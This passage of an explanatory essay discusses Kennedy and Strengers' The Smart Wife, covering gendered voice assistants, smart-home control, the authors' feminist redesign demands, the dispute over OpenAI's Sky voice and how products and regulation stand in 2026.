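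Their evidence that abusers use technology this way comes from other research. Freed and colleagues (2018) studied how abusers exploit technology against their partners, including tracking and spyware. In early findings from research with survivors, Leitão identified smart speakers and hidden cameras as emerging concerns. Press coverage made the Australian study sound more conclusive than it was. iTnews' *Smart home tech sexist, sparks security fears for women* reported that women were "increasingly worried" about being spied on or locked out, but the researchers did not measure whether such worries had grown. The warning is a sound one for designers, but the study doesn't show how often this kind of abuse happens.

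Companies can also gain control over the home. Sadowski, Strengers and Kennedy (2024), in *More work for Big Mother*, an article first published online in 2021, use the name "Big Mother" for a system that appears to offer motherly care while it manages, monitors and makes money from domestic life. They identify three tensions between care and control:

- Smart homes promise more control and choice, but people hand over some of their autonomy to get them.
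- Running a home more efficiently involves more monitoring of the people in it.
- Optimising housework changes the value people place on care.

A camera that lets a parent check on a child illustrates the second tension, because it may also give a company data about the family. In the 2019 study, Kirra used smart devices to help care for children with special needs, and her case raised concerns about what companies might do with personal data. Big Mother is a way of interpreting such cases, not a measurement of how much control companies have. It extends the argument about husbands and wives, since a couple could share every password and chore equally and still have a company collecting their data.

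### Benefits for women, disabled people and older people

Many people in these studies liked their devices. Women in the 2019 study were less patient with faulty technology than men, but they valued assistants that let them do several things at once, remember fewer tasks and entertain guests. Susanne, one of Aagaard's participants, liked being able to check from bed that the front door was locked. Rachel, who took part in the 2019 study and had a debilitating disability, called smart home technology "absolutely brilliant and invaluable". Seeing who was at the door and letting them in by phone saved her energy, and she hoped such devices would make her less dependent on carers.

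Older people had a mixed but often enjoyable experience in a trial in rural New South Wales, described in Monash Lens' *Getting smart*. The 33 participants, whose average age was 82, received devices such as voice assistants, robot vacuums and smart kettles. They played music, did quizzes and asked for jokes. Some found it rude to begin a request with "Hey", and the assistant did not respond when a woman named Hilda used Indigenous language. Blackouts and misunderstood commands also frustrated participants. More than half kept their devices when the trial ended, but until then a technician and the research team had dealt with problems in person and remotely, so participants did not have to do all the digital housekeeping themselves.

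## Her proposals for redesign and their bearing on newer conversational AI

Near the end of the book, in a passage that Sandpoints reproduces, Kennedy and Strengers write that we must either "divorce" the smart wife or renew our vows with her. They choose renewal, by which they mean keeping the devices but overhauling them and the industry behind them. In their Toronto talk, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy, they considered divorce unrealistic because the software is already in people's phones, televisions and speakers and many find it useful. They want the pressure put on technology companies and regulators rather than on customers.

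### Why a different voice is not enough

Kennedy and Strengers told Digital Trends that giving an assistant a man's voice would not go far enough. Strengers said the problem is also "the fundamental personalities that are being designed into these devices". Strengers told Monash Lens that what matters is that the assistant represents one type of femininity, "there to please others", all over the world, not necessarily that she is female.

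Changing an assistant's voice can make some difference, since Angela's sons no longer heard a woman doing the household administration, but it leaves the personality, tasks and responses as they were. Siri, for example, used to answer a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could". In a male voice, that reply would still be flirtatious and treat the insult as harmless fun, and the assistant would still do the chores of a stereotypical wife.

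Switching to a male voice would also leave stereotypes about women's competence in place. The experiment by Videira and DeAndrea suggests that a company could probably make the switch without losing its customers' trust, but those customers might still not take a woman's voice seriously on car repair.

*The Future of Digital Assistants Is Queer*, a WIRED article that the blog pinoydb reposted in 2022, discusses Q, a synthetic voice that sounds neither male nor female. Strengers considered Q a fair example of "queering" an assistant, which means moving it away from conventional ideas of gender, but added that it "can't be the only solution". At its simplest, queering could mean giving assistants several personalities that reflect the many kinds of femininity. The article also suggests introducing masculinity in different ways, as with the robots Pepper and Jibo.

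People may also assign a gender to a machine whose makers intended none. Sonia Porfirieva's *Ona* (2021), a review of *The Smart Wife* in a Russian philosophy journal, retells the book's story of a CNN interview in which the journalist Samuel Burke asked the robot Pepper whether it was a boy or a girl. Pepper replied that it was only a robot, but Burke kept referring to it as female. When the robot broke down and staff brought in another, he joked that this was the good thing about dating robots. Kennedy and Strengers interpret the joke as a nostalgic dream of a woman as something a man can replace. Bazazi and colleagues note that users often attribute a gender to systems such as ChatGPT even when the design gives no explicit cue.

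### The manifesta

Kennedy and Strengers set out their programme in a nine-part "manifesta", a feminine form of "manifesto". Linda Paxling, who reviewed the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, names several of its demands, and other reviews and interviews add to them. The list below follows their descriptions, not the manifesta's own numbering:

- Queer the smart wife's gender, and rethink what counts as feminine and masculine.
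- Change who writes the code.
- Increase the number of women in technology.
- Involve people from the social sciences and humanities, not only programmers and engineers.
- Build in affirmative consent, meaning that a device should require clear agreement and not take silence for a yes. Paxling discusses this mainly in connection with sex robots.
- Adopt ethical guidelines for how companies design and develop the devices, and for how the devices interact with the world.

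Kennedy and Strengers make these demands because they want to raise the status of femininity in technology and in society. For the same reason, they don't try to remove gender from the devices altogether. Porfirieva writes that they ask whether a queer smart wife could improve the standing of both women and wives, and that they seek a society without oppression and violence more than a perfectly ethical machine.

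Kennedy emphasizes the second demand. "One of the main ones is who gets to code," she told Digital Trends. She expects that having more women in the industry would change the perspectives present early in design, when a team imagines its future users and decides how varied they are. This is a reasonable expectation for housework. A team in which nobody has cleared a floor for a robot vacuum may not think of that as part of the job. It is less obvious that women would write a less agreeable assistant, especially if their employer has found that customers like agreeable ones.

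### KAI and the workshop exercise

The chatbot KAI is an example of a different personality. Its designer, Jacqueline Feldman, gave it the character of a bot rather than a human. When a user asks about its gender or makes a sexual suggestion, KAI changes the subject. If a man used the insult that once made Siri "blush", KAI should respond without flirting or pretending to be a woman he could offend.

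Feldman's background is in writing and literature, and Strengers would like more people from fields such as anthropology and sociology to work on AI. KAI therefore fits two of the manifesta's demands, but one case isn't enough to tell whether Feldman's training, her gender or her employer's instructions made the difference.

Other companies have tried something similar. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Capital One's bot Eno answers a question about its gender by talking about binary in the sense of ones and zeros. But a scripted answer is easy to add to an otherwise feminine product. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) reports that recent versions of the main assistants all described themselves as genderless when asked. Amazon told developers that Alexa has no gender identity, but referred to Alexa as "she" in the same guidance ("Alexa isn't a person, but she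 has a persona").

Kennedy and Strengers' workshop exercise, *Choose your own smart wife*, lets people without technical training try designing a voice assistant. Participants at the *Machine Listening* event in October 2020 imagined being a voice-activated smart home system and wrote the script it would use to introduce itself. They had to decide whether it had a name and a personality, what it would listen to, what it could do and what it wouldn't do. They then put the script into a text-to-speech tool and adjusted the accent, tone, pitch and speed until they were happy with the result.

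In small groups, participants compared their systems and discussed whether they had given them a gender or a race, how the voice conveyed it, and whether their system differed from those on the market. The question about what the system won't do is perhaps the most useful, because it makes refusal part of the design from the start. The exercise also shows the industry's influence. It recommends Google's text-to-speech tool, so participants who followed the suggestion had to build their alternative to Google Home with Google's voices.

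### Rottenberg's assessment and the objections

Catherine Rottenberg, a scholar of American and Canadian studies at the University of Nottingham and a co-author of *The Care Manifesto*, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in November 2020. She found its critique of the products sharp, "if somewhat predictable". She called the programme pragmatic because it does not demand an end to smart wives or to "exploitative neoliberal capitalism". She considered the ethical guidelines a key part of the programme. She concluded that Kennedy and Strengers argue convincingly that we need to try to make smart wives queer, eco-friendly and feminist.

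Maines is more doubtful. She accepts the book's warnings about privacy and security, but finds it unclear how a feminist reboot would reduce the risks. This is a serious practical problem. If an abusive man controls the account for a smart lock, giving the assistant a firmer personality would not help his partner leave the house. The demands for consent and ethical guidelines could do more. For example, a company could prevent a camera from sharing footage until every adult in the home had agreed from their own phone. But someone has to turn the principle into such a rule, and an abuser could still pressure his partner into agreeing. Maines's objection is therefore stronger against changes to voice and personality than against rules about who controls a device.

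Kennedy and Strengers acknowledge that their proposals could harm the environment, since a less sexist Alexa might sell better and more devices mean more mining, energy use and waste. Paxling writes that they see the conflict between selling more technology to more people and an ecofeminist position, which links the exploitation of nature to that of women. They answer that it is possible to change the smart wife from within the market while also challenging the market itself, though it is hard to see how a company would do both.

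Porfirieva questions the programme's language. Kennedy and Strengers write that "our smart sisters are women in servitude". Porfirieva asks whether rude users and a feminine voice make a device a woman, and whether the comparison risks defining women only by their experience of oppression.

### Comments since 2023

Kennedy's traceable commentary on gendered technology concerns the voice assistants, appliances and robots on sale before the end of 2022. She has made no traceable statement since 2023 on ChatGPT's voices, generative versions of Alexa or Siri, companion chatbots or humanoid home robots. Her ADM+S profile lists digital inclusion as the focus of her current work. Her views on the newer products are unknown, and her 2020 remarks about Alexa can't be taken as applying to them, because the older products mostly gave short scripted answers while the newer ones hold long conversations.

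Strengers is still working on the subject. According to her Monash University profile, she holds an Australian Research Council fellowship from June 2025 to August 2029 to study "cute" home helper robots and people's relationships with human-like AI. Her team is analysing marketing material and unboxing videos, and visiting trade shows in the main robot-producing countries. According to Monash University's *Home helper robots*, it also plans to follow about 18 Australian households for three to five months each, including early adopters, families with young children and older adults. The project is Strengers', so its findings won't be evidence of Kennedy's views.

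### What has changed in the products

Users now have more voices to choose from. Porfirieva noted in 2021 that Siri offered a male and a female voice, and that Google Assistant labelled its voices by colour, such as "orange" and "red", rather than gender. According to The Star's *The voices of AI are telling us a lot* (2024), when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in September 2023, it offered paying users two feminine voices (Sky and Juniper), two masculine ones (Ember and Cove) and a gender-neutral one (Breeze).

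Default settings have changed less, and a choice of voices helps only if people use it. In January 2026, ABC News still described many default voices as "passive, polite and female" in its introduction to an interview with Vijeyarasa, *Does the Gender of My AI Assistant Matter?* In a University of Lisbon study of Alexa, Cortana, Google Assistant, Siri and ChatGPT, Pedro Costa considers customisation a possible remedy but finds that current solutions tend to reinforce traditional ideas of gender.

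The best-documented change in how assistants respond to abuse is Apple's removal of the "blush" reply, which followed widespread criticism. This ended one example of flirtation, but an assistant that stops flirting may still not object to an insult or change the subject as KAI does. It is harder to establish how consistently the assistants of late 2026 do either.

### The dispute over Sky

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, that could talk with more emotion and handle interruptions. Most of the demonstrations used a female voice, notably one called Sky. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted the single word "Her", the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

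Johansson then revealed that OpenAI had asked her twice to provide a voice and that she had declined. She was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at how much Sky sounded like her. Altman denied that the company had meant to imitate her, but OpenAI paused the use of Sky, as The Persistent reported.

Johansson complained about the use of her likeness. Others objected to the character of the voice, a concern closer to the subject of *The Smart Wife*. The day after the demonstration, Simon Willison called the voice "flirty, giggly" in a post on *Why your voice assistant might be sexist* (2024) and recommended an older article by Chris Baraniuk on gender in voice assistants. The media critic Rusty Foster mocked ChatGPT's readiness to "agree with anything you say". Alex Borkowski of York University in Canada argued in The Conversation on May 23 that the soundalike voice reflected a long history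 of gender stereotyping in technology.

OpenAI's response addressed the likeness but not the wider criticism. Users could already choose a masculine or neutral voice, but that choice doesn't settle the matter, because the company still decided which voice to demonstrate and how it should laugh. The Persistent proposed that OpenAI offer no female voice. That would prevent another Sky, but the manifesta would instead keep femininity in the technology and make it more varied.

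### The manifesta's demands in 2026

Kennedy and Strengers did not make the following comparison. Of the demands listed above, today's products come closest to meeting the one about gender. People can choose among masculine, feminine and sometimes neutral voices, which few could do when Siri appeared. But a wider choice of voices may still offer the same few characters. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) examined voices on the platform of ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company. Listeners described personas such as "The Parisian temptress" as "trying to sound sexy but it's just annoying", and the researchers concluded that the voices repeated dated stereotypes. They studied only one part of the market, so the finding may not hold for general assistants.

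The demand that Kennedy emphasises most remains unmet. The Victorian Women's Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026) puts men at 88 per cent of leading AI researchers worldwide, the same share that Kennedy and Strengers used in 2020. Because the figures are identical, both may come from the same older research, in which case they are weak evidence of a trend. Women make up 30 per cent of Australia's AI industry, according to the Trust. Having a woman in a senior position does not guarantee a different product, since Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, launched GPT-4o.

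Progress on ethical guidelines is partial at best. Amazon's guidance on Alexa's persona shows that companies do write rules about gender, but they can change those rules at any time. The law does little to constrain companies. Most AI assistants will not count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, and gender stereotyping falls short of what the Act prohibits, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026). The ban would cover only extreme cases, such as a voice assistant that distorts a person's behaviour and promotes dangerous conduct. Whether to give an ordinary assistant a pleasing female voice is still mainly up to the company that sells it.
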